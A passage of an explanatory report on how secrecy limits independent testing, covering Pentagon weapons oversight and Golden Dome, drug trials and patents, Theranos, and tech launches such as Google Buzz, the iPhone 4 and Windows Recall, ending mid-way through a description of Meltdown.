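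The services still run most of the tests. For the F-35, a joint team from the services carried out the trials, while DOT&E approved the plan, observed the trials and wrote its own assessment. To do the same for a weapon in a special access program, DOT&E's staff must be given access to the program, and they need a secure room to read and discuss the documents.

The law is also less clear about secret weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, treats some classified programs as outside the legal category of major defense acquisition programs. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asks whether Congress needs an explicit rule to ensure that DOT&E oversees them. Without one, a secret weapon may get independent scrutiny only if DOT&E chooses to add it to its oversight list and has enough staff to monitor it.

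### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and told officials to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gives efficiency and speed as the reasons and does not mention secrecy. It cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and says the cuts will save more than $300 million a year.

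Sources disagree about how many civilians the office had before. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82, and a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126. The authorised positions that GAO lists by area add up to 89:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
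| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the data. Reductions in secure workspace made it harder to oversee anything classified. The cut therefore weakened independent testing most directly where secrecy had already limited the number of reviewers.

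DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cut does not account for all of the drop, since Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. GAO's interviews suggest a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed such a case.

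Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse it, and complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify it. They also repeated a concern of DOT&E's staff that the services might avoid operational tests by using a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts.

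The office has also become less open about its results. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that it had removed all its public reports from its website, including those that recorded the F-35 simulator's delays and its 65 deficiencies. Warren and Norcross saw no clear justification for the removal. They pointed out that the reports were unclassified, and that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified DOT&E report.

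### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump presented his plans for Golden Dome, a national missile defence system, a week before Hegseth's memo. The Pentagon then barred officials from discussing the system for part of 2025, according to Novelly (2026) in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. Congress approved $23 billion for the program in 2025 and required budget data in return. House and Senate negotiators later complained that the administration had not supplied the data and that this was impairing oversight, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say*.

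At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator told General Michael Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, that she appreciated their classified conversations but wanted him to share more with the public. Some members of Congress can therefore learn things about the program that independent engineers cannot.

Lieutenant General Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the House in a written statement that the agency leads the testing. The agency also develops missile defences, so its tests are internal unless somebody else reviews them. Its record gives some reason to want a review, because GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency was testing another weapon, the Next Generation Interceptor, with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth what risk he was accepting by reducing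 DOT&E's oversight of missile defence.

By late August 2026 the Golden Dome program had held its first large-scale tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the tests were meant to validate software and the links that pass data from sensors to weapons, and that the program wanted "to learn where failure is". It is sensible to test those links first because every interception would depend on them, but working software is weak evidence that the system can stop a missile.

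The stated threat to further tests is a lack of funding, not secrecy. DefenseScoop reported that the tests depended on fiscal 2027 funding, most of which Congress had yet to pass. The Pentagon puts Golden Dome's total cost at $180 billion, while some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing on money already committed from the 2026 budget.

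## How do medical products get outside trials when companies keep secrets?

The Pentagon can buy a weapon that almost nobody outside the program has examined, but a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has tested the drug on patients and shown the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may still keep a great deal secret during this process.

The rules for blood tests are looser. Theranos sold tests based on secret technology for nearly two years before independent researchers compared its results with those of other laboratories.

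### One drug's route to approval

Italy approved the antibiotic rifaximin in 1985, and the FDA approved it in 2004 for travellers' diarrhoea. Its American seller, Salix, also wanted to market it for irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, so Salix needed new trials. The Federal Circuit's 2024 patent ruling in *Salix Pharmaceuticals, Ltd. v. Norwich Pharmaceuticals Inc* describes much of what followed.

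A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on people must first send the FDA a file. This describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the results of earlier studies, and the protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial. The file contains trade secrets that the company would never show a rival, and FDA staff commit a federal crime if they reveal them. The agency won't even confirm that a file exists unless the company has already made it public. The Pentagon treats some special access programs the same way, but the FDA's reviewers work for a separate agency that can block the sale. (Some people want to give outside evaluators of AI models similar confidential access.)

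The company must also share the protocol with investigators, the doctors who run the trial, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. According to the European Patent Office's *T 0670/20* (2022), investigators in two trials of edoxaban, a blood thinner, had a duty of confidentiality but patients did not. The public notices for those trials encouraged patients to discuss taking part with their doctor, relatives and friends, because people can't give informed consent unless they are free to talk about the trial.

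Ford's fleet customers, by contrast, drove trucks without knowing what was new about them. The rifaximin trial did keep patients and doctors from knowing who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. This kind of secrecy, called double-blinding, improves a trial because it stops people's hopes from influencing the results.

On 22 December 2005 an outline of the trial appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US government register. Patients were to take 275, 550 or 1,100 milligrams twice a day for two or four weeks. Since 2007 federal law has required companies to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must usually post a summary of the results within a year of finishing the main measurements, though they can delay this while seeking approval. Registration makes a trial hard to hide, because anyone can see that it started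 and ask what happened.

In September 2007, Salix issued a press release reporting an improvement among patients who took 550 milligrams twice a day. It did not discuss those who took 1,100. Judge Tiffany Cunningham, who partly dissented in the patent case, cited later evidence that the higher dose had done no better than the placebo at giving adequate relief. She thought an expert might have guessed this because the press release left that dose out. The FDA approved rifaximin for the condition in 2015, almost a decade after the outline appeared.

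For most of that time, outsiders knew that the trial existed, which doses it compared and what Salix chose to announce, but they did not have individual patient records or the full manufacturing details. Confidentiality therefore reduced the number of people who could check the trial without reducing the number of patients in it. This is a drawback because few others could notice if the FDA's reviewers misread the data.

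Doctors were meanwhile prescribing rifaximin for irritable bowel syndrome before it was approved for that use, which American law allows. This large-scale real-world use was a poor substitute for a trial. Cunningham noted that the market research cited in the case did not show what doses doctors had prescribed.

The European Union now publishes more than this, and publishes it earlier. Fux, Ehlich and colleagues explain in *Clinical Trial Inventions in the Squeeze* that, under rules in force since June 2024, the EU releases key facts about most trials when the first member state decides on the application, before any patient has enrolled. A company uploads a full protocol for the authorities and a redacted one for the public. The company may black out manufacturing processes, plans for other uses and doses that are not yet public. Where a form doesn't allow redaction, it can in exceptional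 cases enter zeros in place of the dose. National authorities have no duty to compare the two versions, so a secret that the company forgets to redact may become public.

### Testing in public before applying for a patent

Trials also reveal the drug itself, and a company can lose its patent as a result, as Airwick did after testing its carpet deodoriser in homes. But American courts have long protected inventors who need to experiment in public.

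The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Elizabeth v. American Nicholson Pavement Co* (1877). In 1848 Samuel Nicholson laid about 75 feet of wooden paving at his own expense beside a toll gate on a road out of Boston. Wagons carrying five or six tons stopped and started there, giving the paving the hardest test he could arrange. He visited almost daily, struck the blocks with his cane and asked the toll collector how people liked them. He applied for a patent in 1854, six years after laying the paving, although the law barred patents on inventions that had been in public use for more than two years.

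The city of Elizabeth, New Jersey, later laid similar paving and argued in court that the Boston trial made Nicholson's patent invalid. The justices disagreed. They wrote that a street pavement "cannot be experimented upon satisfactorily except on a highway" and that its durability takes years to establish. Nicholson had not sold the paving or let anyone else lay it, and had kept it "under his own eyes". They added that the public benefits when an inventor tests an invention properly before patenting it.

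Nicholson had no confidentiality agreement with the wagon drivers, and anyone could see his paving. His patent survived because of his purpose and his control. A company that sends patients home with pills has much less control.

European law is stricter than American law about disclosure before a patent filing. The European Patent Office's *T 0007/07* (2011) applied this law to Yasmin, a contraceptive pill. Bayer's patent covered pills in which one hormone, drospirenone, was ground into very fine particles. Women in the United States had taken the pills in trials between December 1996 and July 1998, more than a year before the first patent application on 31 August 1999. The principal investigators had signed confidentiality agreements, but the women had not, and some had never returned their unused pills.

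Bayer argued that the women had an implied duty of secrecy. It also pointed out that an American court had thought it unethical to make them sign an agreement, since they needed to be able to discuss the pills with their husbands and doctors. The appeal board replied that these arguments contradicted each other, and that the reason for a disclosure made no difference. By handing out the pills, Bayer had "effectively lost control over them".

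The women in the trial knew which hormones they were taking, but not that one hormone was finely ground. Bayer said nobody would have had a reason to check the particle size, and that an analysis would have needed more pills than might have been available. The board held that the public needs no reason to examine a product. A chemist could calibrate an instrument with other material and then measure the particles in a single pill. The board therefore concluded that giving out the pills had made the invention public, and it revoked the patent.

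If Bayer had applied for the patent before the first woman took a pill, the trials could not have counted against it, but the patent's term would have begun more than two and a half years earlier.

The edoxaban ruling shows another way to run a trial without making the invention public. Some patients had left hospital with tablets to finish at home, and rivals cited the Yasmin decision against the patent. This time the board found that the patients had agreed to take the tablets as instructed or return them, and that investigators had orders to account for the leftovers. The patients were free to talk about the trial but not to give the tablets away, so the invention had not become public. A company can therefore protect a European patent by keeping track of the pills, without requiring patients to keep the trial secret. Keeping track may be harder with thousands of people over several years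 than with hip-surgery patients over ten days.

### When a protocol counts against a patent

A company can also lose a patent because of trial details it has made public. Salix had patented the use of 550 milligrams of rifaximin three times a day (1,650 milligrams in total). Norwich, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that this dose was obvious from two earlier documents. The first was the trial outline on ClinicalTrials.gov, which included 550-milligram doses but only twice a day. The second was a 2006 article by researchers who had given patients 400 milligrams three times a day and thought the best dose might be higher.

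Two of the three judges agreed with Norwich. They reasoned that an expert who read both documents would have tried the next dose up and reasonably expected it to work. They were reluctant to say that a trial plan alone could make an untested dose obvious. Cunningham objected that neither document mentioned 1,650 milligrams, and that the researchers had only said a higher dose "may" be better.

Even after the decision, Salix's other patents, on using rifaximin for a brain disorder caused by liver disease, blocked Norwich's product until October 2029. Several drug companies had filed briefs supporting Salix. Holman (2024) reports their complaint that the law makes them publish their trials and then lets rivals use the publications against their patents.

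The newer European rules add to this worry because they make whole protocols public, often including the scientific reasons to expect the drug to work. Fux and colleagues report that European appeal boards have generally found that a treatment's effect still counts as new under patent law when only the trial plan has been published, because a reader couldn't be certain of the effect without results. A rival can still argue that the plan made the effect obvious.

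Companies therefore have good reason to apply for patents before a trial begins. They would often apply early anyway, since a competitor might apply first and investors like patents. None of the rulings shows how much earlier companies apply because of what a trial might reveal.

### What early filing does to long trials

A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application. If a company applies on the day its trial begins and starts selling the drug on the day the trial ends, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while a twelve-year trial leaves eight.

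American law can restore some of the lost time by extending the patent for up to five years, as long as the total after approval does not exceed 14. The drug with the three-year trial already has more than 14 years, so it gets no extension. The other drug could go from eight years to at most 13.

Companies also value money less the longer they have to wait for it. If a drug earns the same profit every year from approval in year *T* until the patent expires in year 20, and the company discounts future profit at a rate *r*, the patent is worth this many years' profit on the day of application:

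(e^(−*rT*) − e^(−20*r*)) / *r*

The table uses a discount rate of 10% a year.

| | 3-year trial | 12-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Protected years after approval | 17 | 8 |
| Protected years with the longest extension | 17 | 13 |
| Value in years' profit, no extension | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Value in years' profit, longest extension | 6.1 | 2.2 |

Without an extension, the drug with the short trial is worth almost four times as much, even if patients need both equally. The patent's early start explains only part of the difference. If each drug had a full 20 years of protection from the day of approval, the one with the short trial would still be worth about 2.5 times as much, because its profits would come nine years sooner.

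Economists can look for this effect in cancer research. A trial that measures whether a drug prolongs life takes longer when patients live longer, so trials usually last longer in early-stage cancer than in late-stage cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), compared the number of trials registered between 1973 and 2011 for each type and stage of cancer with patients' five-year survival rates.

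They found roughly twice as many trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs as for cancers that had not spread. About 10% of patients survived five years when the cancer had spread to distant organs, compared with about 70% when it had not spread. The pattern was stronger in private trials than in publicly funded ones. Williams told Manufacturing Chemist that there is "less investment in drugs that take a longer time to complete" (*Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*).

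Blood cancers provided a useful comparison because researchers can often judge a leukaemia treatment by its effect on blood and bone marrow, which serves as a stand-in for survival, or surrogate endpoint. This keeps trials short even when patients live for years, and research on these cancers did not decline as survival rose. The economists roughly estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortage of long-term research.

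That figure depends on how much extra research companies would have done and how many lives it would have saved, so it is much less certain than the trial counts. The counts also have limits, because a small trial counts as much as a large one. Early-stage cancer may also attract fewer drug trials because surgery often cures it. The blood cancers help rule this out, but they differ from solid tumours in other ways. Budish and colleagues propose two causes, companies' impatience and the fixed length of patents, either of which could produce the same pattern.

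A 2018 study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, found contrary evidence: companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancers. Five-year survival at stage III is about 72% for breast, 99% for prostate and 89% for bowel cancer, compared with 20% for stomach and 31% for liver cancer. This is a weak rebuttal because the cancers companies focused on are some of the most common, so they offer more customers, and a prostate cancer trial may still enrol only men whose disease has spread. Budish and his co-authors compared stages of cancer as well as types.

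The evidence that long trials discourage investment is fairly good, but the role of confidentiality is mostly inferred. Companies apply for patents early because they can't keep a drug secret throughout its trials, and long trials then use up patent time. None of the researchers measured whether the difficulty of keeping secrets causes the early applications. If this explanation is right, the harm is that some drugs are never developed, which leaves no failed product to investigate.

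The economists consider three remedies: subsidies for long-term research, changes to patents and wider use of surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage. Surrogate endpoints would shorten trials, but a drug that shrinks tumours does not always prolong life. Regulators would accept a less realistic test so that companies test more drugs.

### Theranos and the laboratory exemption

Theranos said it could run common blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. Its small tubes held up to 150 microlitres of blood, about a tenth of what an ordinary test needs. Its prices averaged about a fifth of those at Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American laboratory companies. Customers in Arizona had their blood taken at retail outlets, and Theranos shipped the samples to its laboratory in Newark, California.

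A manufacturer that sells test kits to other laboratories generally needs FDA clearance or approval first. The law firm Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The FDA has long chosen not to enforce its device rules against such tests, and nearly all the tests Theranos offered were in this category. A different agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, oversaw the laboratory itself. Certified laboratories must periodically analyse standard samples to show that they get accurate results, but this only checks laboratories that are already working, and no one has to examine a new technology before the public can buy it.

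Theranos's technology also stayed out of scientific journals. In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, criticised this as "stealth research" in the medical journal JAMA. Newspapers and magazines had reported the company's claims and its valuation of about $9 billion, but other scientists had almost no published data to examine. Peer review would not have guaranteed that the tests worked. Drug companies also keep data from other scientists, but they must show it to the FDA, whereas Theranos had not had to show anyone its data for most of its tests.

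Theranos's business partners could have insisted on inspecting its laboratory. According to *Bad Blood*, a 2018 book by the journalist John Carreyrou, the pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant in 2010 while it was negotiating with Theranos. Theranos would not show him its laboratory and turned down his suggestion that 50 patients have their blood tested by both Theranos and Stanford's hospital. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because its executives feared that a rival chain would make a deal first.

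Some of Theranos's own staff knew of problems. *Startup Ethics* recounts that Erika Cheung, who joined as a laboratory associate in October 2013, ran a sample with a known vitamin D level through the Edison, the company's own machine, before testing a patient. The machine failed twice, with readings more than two standard deviations from the correct value. A colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result.

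If errors follow a normal distribution, a working machine will fail such a check about 5% of the time and fail twice in a row about 0.2% of the time, so two failures in a row were a strong sign of a fault. Cheung later testified at the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, that staff often deleted data this way and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier. The company's internal tests had detected a problem, but nobody outside the company could see the results.

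In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Secrecy made the deception easier to keep up, and the laboratory exemption allowed the company to start selling tests without independent evidence. Secrecy alone was not to blame, since an honest company with the same trade secrets could have stopped selling tests that failed its checks.

### The independent comparison

For *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (2016), Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues got around the secrecy by sending people to Theranos as customers. In the last week of July 2015, they recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona. Each volunteer had blood drawn from a vein twice, up to six and a half hours apart, and visited two Theranos outlets for finger pricks in between. The researchers split the blood from each vein draw into three samples for Quest and LabCorp. The labs took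 the same 22 measurements from every sample.

The volunteers fasted and avoided exercise, so their blood should have changed little between visits. The researchers evaluated each company only by its results, because doctors also act on results without knowing how a laboratory got them.

| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per volunteer | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Measurements missing | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
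| Results outside the laboratory's normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The odds of an abnormal result were 1.6 times as high at Theranos (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 1.8). In healthy people, many of these abnormal results were probably false alarms, which can lead to further tests and unnecessary worry.

The cholesterol results were more troubling because they erred in the other direction. At 200 milligrams per decilitre, a common threshold for concern, Theranos's readings were 9.3% lower than those of the other laboratories, so a patient who measured 200 at Quest or LabCorp would have got about 181 from Theranos. Quest and LabCorp differed from each other by only 1.9%. Federal standards allow a total error of 10% for this test, and Theranos's bias alone was close to that limit, before counting any random error. A doctor relying on the lower figure might not prescribe a statin to a patient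 who needed one.

But most of Theranos's results in the study agreed with the other laboratories', including those for triglycerides and red blood cells. Fifteen of the 22 measurements differed significantly between companies, and the company that differed was not always Theranos. LabCorp, for example, consistently reported lower white blood cell counts.

Sixty people were enough to reveal a bias that affected nearly everyone, but there was only a 45% chance that they would include anyone with a fault that affected 1% of customers. The volunteers were also healthy, so the results are weak evidence of how the tests performed in sick people. Because Theranos did not receive several samples from the same draw, the researchers couldn't measure how consistent its results were. They also couldn't tell whether the differences came from the finger prick, the handling of the blood or the machines.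 Kidd and colleagues noted that the technical details were still unavailable after they finished the study.

The researchers collected blood for five days and did not need Theranos to reveal anything, but they could make the comparison only because the tests were already on sale. Before the launch, they would have needed the company's cooperation.

### The current American rules

In May 2024 the FDA tried to bring laboratory-developed tests under its rules for medical devices by changing its definition of diagnostic products to include those made by laboratories. A federal court in Texas struck down the change on 31 March 2025 because it found that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FDA did not appeal, and restored the old wording on 19 September 2025, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

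AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion specialists, had opposed the change, arguing that the cost could burden laboratories, stifle innovation and harm patient care. These are reasonable concerns, because many hospital laboratories develop tests for rare conditions that no manufacturer would find profitable, and they have no trade secret to protect. But the exemption depends on where a laboratory makes and uses a test, not on whether outsiders know how the test works. So a company can still sell a secret blood test without first showing the FDA that it is accurate, as long as the company designs, makes and runs the test in one laboratory.

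## What did technology companies miss when they kept launches secret?

Software needs even less outside approval than a blood test. American regulators check a new phone's radio, but a company can release a social network or a new Windows feature to millions of people without their approval. Google, Apple and Microsoft could therefore decide who tried their products first.

### Google Buzz

On 9 February 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. To avoid starting people off with an empty page, Buzz automatically connected them to the people they emailed and chatted with most. It then listed these connections on each user's public Google profile by default, so strangers could see whom the user contacted most.

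According to the FTC, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, Google received thousands of complaints about Buzz, and the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, employers and competitors. Techdirt's *Missed Use Case?* (2010) noted that the lists could reveal a reporter's confidential sources. MIT Technology Review (2010) described a woman who wrote an anonymous blog about surviving her husband's abuse and found that Buzz had made her ex-husband and his friends her followers. The FTC also alleged that some people who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" still ended up in parts of the network.

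Google had tested Buzz on about 20,000 employees. It had not used its Trusted Tester program, which lets employees' friends and relatives try unreleased products, according to Kobie's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*. An unnamed source told CNET that outsiders had also secretly tried Buzz in Google's usability lab (*What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash*, 2010). If so, those tests didn't prevent the problem. Users noticed the exposed contacts within 24 hours of launch, according to Boulton's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* (2010).

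Google said the employee trial had found no problems. By the 3/*n* rule, 20,000 independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.015%, or about one user in 6,700. But that bound applies only to people like Google's employees, who may well have emailed mostly each other. The kind of test also matters. Dana Chisnell, a usability consultant, told MIT Technology Review that such research mainly checks whether people can complete a task, such as adding a friend. Buzz could have passed that test with any number of people, because following contacts was easy and the harm came from who could see the list of contacts a user followed.

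Four days after launching Buzz, Google began suggesting people to follow instead of choosing them automatically. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that people could still become a user's followers automatically, and that users had to keep checking for and blocking them. Google later agreed to put $8.5 million into privacy education to settle a lawsuit, according to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration*. Google's 2011 settlement with the FTC required independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. Buzz's product manager, Todd Jackson, acknowledged that testing on employees had not been enough, and Google considered changing how it tested new Buzz features, according to GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010).

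Secrecy is a weak explanation for the missing tests, because Google already trusted the friends and relatives in its Trusted Tester program with unreleased products. Jackson said Google didn't offer Buzz as an optional experiment within Gmail because Buzz needed mass usage to be useful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Google Buzz isn’t labeled ‘beta’* (2010). This worry was reasonable, since most people had ignored a similar opt-in network from Yahoo, but it doesn't explain why Google skipped the Trusted Testers.

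The Google Buzz team may have skipped standard trials out of haste. CircleID's *Google Buzzkill*, by the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon, cites a BBC report that the team did so to launch quickly. TechRadar's *We talk to Todd Jackson, the man in charge of Gmail* reports that Google had been experimenting with the idea for four years, but it had put the work aside for other projects, so the team could still have rushed at the end.

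### The iPhone 4

Secrecy may have mattered more for the iPhone 4, which went on sale on 24 June 2010. Apple had used the steel band around the phone's edge as the antenna. A hand over the lower left corner weakened the signal, and the phone could drop a call where reception was already poor.

Owners began reporting this fault soon after the launch. A tester at Consumer Reports (2010), an independent product reviewer, could not reproduce it at its laboratory in Yonkers, New York, but he and a colleague then lost the signal repeatedly a few miles to the north. On 12 July, 18 days after the launch, Consumer Reports said it could not recommend the phone.

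The Wall Street Journal blamed secrecy for the iPhone 4's antenna fault. According to AppleInsider's *Apple has no plans for iPhone 4 recall*, the newspaper reported that Apple gave phone carriers "stealth" phones, disguised so that nobody could touch the phone itself. The Journal's unnamed sources also said that Apple gave carriers fewer phones than other manufacturers did, and little time with them. A cover could easily hide the fault because it keeps the user's skin off the antenna, as did the free case Apple eventually offered as a remedy.

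An iPhone 4 prototype lost in a bar before the launch was in a case that disguised it as the previous model, according to HotHardware's *Did a BFF and Secrecy Hide the iPhone 4's Antenna Problems?*. The article also speculated that an AT&T tower at Apple's headquarters made reception there too good to reveal the antenna fault. An exchange at Apple's press conference on 16 July lent this some support. A reporter said he had gripped a BlackBerry the way Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had described, and it still had four bars. Jobs replied, "We are not in a weak cell spot," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Blog* (2010).

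Apple gave a very different account of its testing. After the press conference, it showed journalists its laboratories, which had cost more than $100 million and had 17 chambers that block outside radio signals. Engadget's *Inside Apple's 'black lab' wireless testing facilities* (2010) describes foam hands, plastic heads full of liquid that imitates human tissue, and a ring of antennas around a chair where a person sits holding a phone. SlashGear's *Inside Apple's Antenna Design And Test Labs* describes vans for testing phones on the road, with tinted windows to stop people from seeing in. Ruben Caballero, a senior engineer, said the iPhone 4 had been in testing for two years, but would not say how much of that involved people holding it.

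Jobs also said Apple had known that gripping the phone would weaken the signal, because every smartphone has this problem. If that is true, Apple's tests had found the weak spot, but the company missed how much customers would mind. Jobs denied a Bloomberg report that an engineer had warned him about the design.

The effect on calls was small on average. Jobs said that, compared with the previous model, the iPhone 4 dropped less than one additional call per hundred, and that only 0.55% of buyers had contacted Apple about reception. He did not give the total rate of dropped calls. If it was 2% on the old phone and 3% on the new one, testers would have to make about 3,800 calls on each phone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more calls if the difference were smaller, and a few carrier engineers with disguised phones might never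 have noticed the difference.

Apple had managed a larger trial before. In 2007 about 200 technicians secretly used the first iPhone for ten weeks and logged over 5,000 hours of voice calls, according to MacRumors' *Stress Testing the iPhone* (2007). If the average call lasted five minutes, that makes 60,000 calls. They walked around cities as well as dropping the phone on concrete, and Apple improved the sound quality as a result. Apple could therefore keep a phone secret and still test it extensively in the field. (A phone's shape gives it away, so its maker can't do what AI companies do when they let the public try unreleased models under code names.)

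The evidence that disguises hid the fault comes from unnamed sources, and Apple declined to discuss its development methods with the Journal. One disguised prototype does not show that all of them were disguised, and Ross Rubin, an industry analyst, told Xconomy (*Was ‘Antennagate’ a Side Effect of Apple’s Secrecy Culture?*, 2010) that there was "no evidence" Apple had tested too few phones without disguises.

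Secrecy had a better documented effect on the supply of phone cases. Jobs said Apple did not show new designs to case makers because they had a history of putting the designs online, and customers who know about a new phone stop buying the current one. As a result, few cases were ready at launch, and only about 20% of buyers left the shop with one. The rest had bare phones, so secrecy probably made the fault more common among customers, whether or not it affected the tests.

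Apple offered free cases to everyone who bought the phone by 30 September and full refunds to anyone still unhappy, but it did not change the antenna straight away. It also corrected the software that converted signal strength into bars, which Jobs said had made the signal loss look worse than it was.

### Windows Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Microsoft planned to release a preview on 18 June to everyone who bought one of its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI.

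Microsoft normally tries new features on Windows Insiders, members of the public who volunteer to use unfinished versions of Windows, but it did not do so with Recall. Cherry (2024), in *Recall Recalled*, writes that the feature was a "tightly guarded secret" during development. The Verge, quoted by Siegler, also reported that Microsoft had developed it in secret.

After the announcement, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont obtained Recall and got it working on a PC without the special chip. He described the results about a week later in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Recall extracted the text from each picture and saved it in a database on the PC. As Willison (2024) explained, a malicious program could steal a long record of somebody's activity by copying a single file. Beaumont tried this with an ordinary data-stealing program. Microsoft's security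 software detected the program, but too late to protect the data.

In early June, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it withdrew the general preview and promised to give Recall to Insiders first, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024). Insiders with Copilot+ PCs got it on 22 November, in a new version that Microsoft describes in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

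| | Planned for June 2024 | Previewed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First outside users | Everyone with a new Copilot+ PC | Volunteers with Copilot+ PCs |
| Saving pictures of the screen | On by default | Off by default |
| Opening Recall | No extra check after signing in to Windows | Face, fingerprint or PIN |
| Stored text | Readable by other programs the user runs | Encrypted until the user passes the check |
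| Passwords and card numbers | Saved if visible on screen | Not saved if Recall detects them |

Microsoft also invited Insiders to report security flaws through its bug bounty program, and it listed faults it already knew about. For example, Recall could save a website open in a split screen even if the user had excluded that site.

This is only a rough comparison of testing with and without outsiders, because Microsoft also had five more months to work on Recall. The Insiders didn't prompt the main changes either. Microsoft described the encrypted design in September, two months before they received it, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. It was responding to criticism from people who had obtained the first version outside any official trial. The Verge reported that Microsoft had also found some of the problems itself and had begun testing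 changes before the withdrawal.

In March 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah sent Microsoft a tool that waits for the user to open the new version of Recall, then collects the data after Windows has decrypted it. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the tool doesn't need administrator rights. Hagenah compared the design to a titanium vault door with drywall beside it. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed, since the attacker must already be running a program in the user's account. Beaumont's data thief worked the same way, so the redesign made this attack harder but still possible.

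Microsoft clearly kept Recall secret and skipped its usual public trial. It is reasonable to infer that it skipped the trial to protect the secret, because a feature that Insiders can download is no longer secret. The deadline set by the new PCs could also have been a reason. Cherry adds that Microsoft seems to have built Recall without a proper security review, which it could have done in private.

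### Fixing a flaw before attackers hear of it

The people who repair security flaws have a stronger reason for secrecy. Once a flaw is public, attackers can start writing programs to exploit it, and computer owners may have no defence until a fix arrives. Publishing only the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Those who know of a flaw therefore often agree to an embargo, keeping it from the public while they prepare fixes. The secrecy leaves fewer people to test those fixes.

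Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in computer processors, were under embargo for seven months. Both exploit the way a modern processor saves time by working ahead. In a Meltdown attack, a program asks for a byte of memory that it has no right to see:

1. The processor fetches the secret byte before it has finished checking permission.
2. The program uses the byte's value, from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 places in its own memory, and reads from that place.
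3. The permission check fails and the processor throws away the results, but the place that the program read stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory.
4. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one gives away the secret byte.

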